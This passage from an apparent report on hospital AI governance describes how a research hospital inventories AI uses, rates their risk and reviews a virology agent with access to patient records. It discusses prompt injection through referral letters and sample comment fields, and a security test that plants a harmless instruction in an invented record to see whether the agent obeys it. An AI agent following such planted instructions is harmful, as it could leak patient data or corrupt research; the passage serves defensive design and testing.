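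Tarnbrook should list its agents without waiting for the playbooks. It should also read the playbooks critically, because the group's remit is security. For example, Anderson suggested that a defensive agent might respond to an intrusion within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve the response. Disconnecting an office laptop by mistake does little harm, but disconnecting infusion pumps could hurt someone. Tarnbrook would therefore authorise agents in advance to disconnect infected office laptops, but leave the decision to disconnect pumps to a person.

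### One process for three departments

Tarnbrook hospital creates one process for its three officers. If each officer kept a list and held a meeting, the same agent would appear on three lists under three descriptions.

The inventory has one entry for every AI use, listing its owner, purpose, model and fallback, the data it can read, the actions it can take, and its keys. Purchasing records won't cover every use, because suppliers add AI to existing products through automatic updates. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that hospitals often can't see all the AI components that reach them through layers of suppliers. Tarnbrook therefore also searches its network traffic for AI services and gives staff a month to declare unapproved tools without punishment.

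**Risk rating.** The owner scores three kinds of possible harm from 0 to 3: injury to a patient, misuse of biology, and damage to data or computers. The overall rating is the highest of the three scores, because an average would let two low scores hide a high one. The rating goes up by one if the tool reads text from outsiders and can act without approval.

**Decision makers.** The rating determines who decides and how long they may take:

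| Rating | Example | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Drafting training material | Head of the department, with a checklist | 2 working days |
| 2 | Dosing advice that a doctor checks | Officer for the highest-scoring harm, with one colleague from another field | 10 working days |
| 3 or 4 | Agent that runs code on sensitive data | Chief medical officer, privacy officer, biosafety officer and head of security | 15 working days |

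If the four can't agree, the chief executive decides and writes down the reason. The chief information officer advises but has no vote, because he bought most of the products. The Council's lists of suggested committee members include clinicians, lawyers, security staff and patient advocates but no biosafety officer, so a research hospital that copied them would leave out the person most likely to recognise a dangerous virus project.

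Staff report anything odd to one telephone number, whether it looks like a wrong dose, a strange laboratory query or a stolen login. The person on duty can pause the agent and must call all four decision makers within an hour if the rating is 3 or 4. This matters because several deadlines may start at once. OpenAI's biology terms and the federal research policy each allow 24 hours for a report, and HIPAA allows 60 days to tell patients about a data breach. A security analyst who investigated alone over a weekend could miss both 24-hour deadlines without knowing they existed.

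### A virology agent that can reach patient records

Tarnbrook's virologist proposes an agent that would work overnight. It would read patients' notes to find people whose respiratory infection has lasted more than 30 days, match them to stored samples, and compare the virus sequences with her measurements of how mutations resist antibodies. In the morning it would recommend which samples to grow. She wants to run it on a model from OpenAI's biology programme and expects it to save her eight hours a week.

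The proposal might pass if each officer reviewed it separately. The privacy officer would see a report without names, the head of security would see an account that can't change any records, and the biosafety officer would see a computer analysis with no new experiment. Reviewing it together, they would notice that the agent can connect a patient to a virus, and the virus to mutations that evade antibodies. The agent can also run code, and it reads referral letters from strangers.

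The virologist scores the agent 1 for injury to patients, 3 for misuse of biology and 2 for damage to data. The rating starts from the highest score, 3, and the combination of outside text and unapproved code raises it to 4. Had the rating started from the average, 2, a version of the agent that read no outside text would have gone to just one officer and a colleague, despite scoring 3 for misuse of biology.

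The four decision makers first ask whether the search needs a language model. Test dates are already in the laboratory database, so an ordinary query can find infections that lasted more than 30 days. The project then no longer needs the referral letters, which were the main route for prompt injection. The research ethics board still has to approve the use of patients' data. A member of the privacy office runs the query once a week.

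The query produces a list of sample codes. The file that connects codes to patients stays in the privacy office. A technician copies the coded sequences to the laboratory's isolated computer, where an in-house model writes and runs the analysis on the virologist's measurements. If a malicious instruction remains in a sample's comment field, it might spoil the analysis, but it can't make the model send the data anywhere because the computer has no network connection. Under the hospital's existing data rules, the virologist may still ask OpenAI's model about statistical methods.

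The agent gets its own account on that computer and can access only one project folder. The account expires after 90 days unless the biosafety officer renews it. She and a second scientist must approve any recommendation before anyone grows the virus, and an experiment that could make the virus more dangerous still needs the federal review of the research. Before the first run, the security team hides a harmless instruction in an invented sample record, such as one to create an empty file, and checks whether the agent obeys it and whether the log records the attempt.

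The in-house model makes more mistakes, and the virologist gets a list weekly instead of nightly. The technician also spends an hour moving files. If the new arrangement saves the virologist five hours, the laboratory's net gain is four, half of what she had hoped for. She can ask for a stronger model later, but she would have to show what the weaker one got wrong. The decision took one meeting, and most of the safety came from giving the agent less to do.

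### Where the aims conflict

An investigator wants every prompt, answer and action logged, while the privacy officer wants as few copies of patients' records as possible. The inquiry into the Anthropic test incident, which went unnoticed from January to August, would have failed if the logs had been kept only briefly. Tarnbrook keeps two logs for its research agents. The activity log records the time, agent, authorising person, tool and file number, but no text. It is kept for six years, the period for which HIPAA requires hospitals to keep their security documentation. The full text is kept for one year in encrypted storage that two people must open together. Keeping it for investigations carries a risk, because a thief who got into that storage would find a year of prompts.

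Clinical advice is subject to a different rule because doctors may need it later. The Council recommends keeping logs with the medical record if an AI's output informed a decision about care. It also asks hospitals to keep each deployed version of a model, including its weights. Tarnbrook can do that for its in-house model but not for Fable, whose weights never leave Anthropic and its cloud partners.

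The Council's guide puts patient safety first when clinical benefit conflicts with security. It rules out any product with an uncontrolled security risk that threatens patient safety, however useful the product is. The committee may allow other risks to continue for a limited time if it records its reasons and adds protection.

That order doesn't settle what to do about an infusion pump. An untested patch might change the dose, an unpatched flaw might let an intruder change it, and removing several hundred pumps would also put patients at risk. Tarnbrook moves the pumps to a separate part of the network on the first day to reduce the risk during the exposure period, then installs the patch when the maker approves it. The heads of security and clinical engineering both sign the delay and give it an end date. If there is still no patch by then, they have to decide again rather than let the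 exception become permanent.

AI models create the reverse problem, because the supplier may install an update before the hospital can test it. The Council wants hospitals to verify every material update before full use and be able to return to the earlier version, though returning may restore the flaw that the update fixed. Tarnbrook can do both when it chooses a new model, but Anthropic can change the filter around that model overnight. For filter changes, Tarnbrook relies on its nightly test questions and pauses the affected task if the answers shift.

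### Delay and small hospitals

A joint committee could easily become slow. Its four members have to find a time to meet, each may ask for another document, and a committee that fears blame can always postpone a decision. Staff who wait three months for an answer may use an AI tool through a private account in the meantime, so excessive caution would increase the unapproved use that the process is meant to find.

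Whether the joint process is slower depends on what it replaces. If three departments each took three weeks and reviewed a proposal one after another, the virologist would wait nine weeks. The joint limit is 15 working days, or three. The total effort can also fall, because most tools never reach the committee. Suppose Tarnbrook's first inventory finds 60 uses:

| Rating | Uses | Time for each | People | Staff hours |
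|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 45 | 15 minutes | 1 | about 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 hour | 2 | 24 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 2 hours | 4 | 24 |

That comes to about 59 hours, compared with 180 if three departments each spent an hour on every use. The saving disappears if owners rate every use 3 to protect themselves or 1 to avoid the committee. The privacy officer therefore checks ten low-rated entries each quarter, and the committee reports its average waiting time to staff.

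A 40-bed hospital can't run even this version, and the Council doesn't expect it to. For hospitals with fewer than 200 beds, the Council's guide recommends assigning the work to an existing quality or compliance committee, with one leader as part-time coordinator. It recommends a subcommittee for hospitals with 200 to 500 beds and a separate committee only for larger ones. A small hospital with no virology laboratory also has no virus data to protect. It could keep a one-page inventory, forbid agents to change records, and ask a larger hospital in its region to review rare exceptions. Such hospitals can't avoid the subject, since Bettelheim reports that states are spending part of their new federal rural health money on AI.

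A new committee that only adds to the list of known security problems would take time away from fixing them, which is a better argument against creating one than its slowness. Hospitals dealt with only 6% of the security risks they had identified in the first quarter of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier, according to figures from the company Fortified Health Security, cited by MedTech Dive. The fall may partly reflect the large number of newly discovered flaws, but it means that many hospitals already know about far more problems than they can fix. Tarnbrook's committee can switch off a tool that nobody has time to secure, which takes an afternoon and costs less than fixing it.
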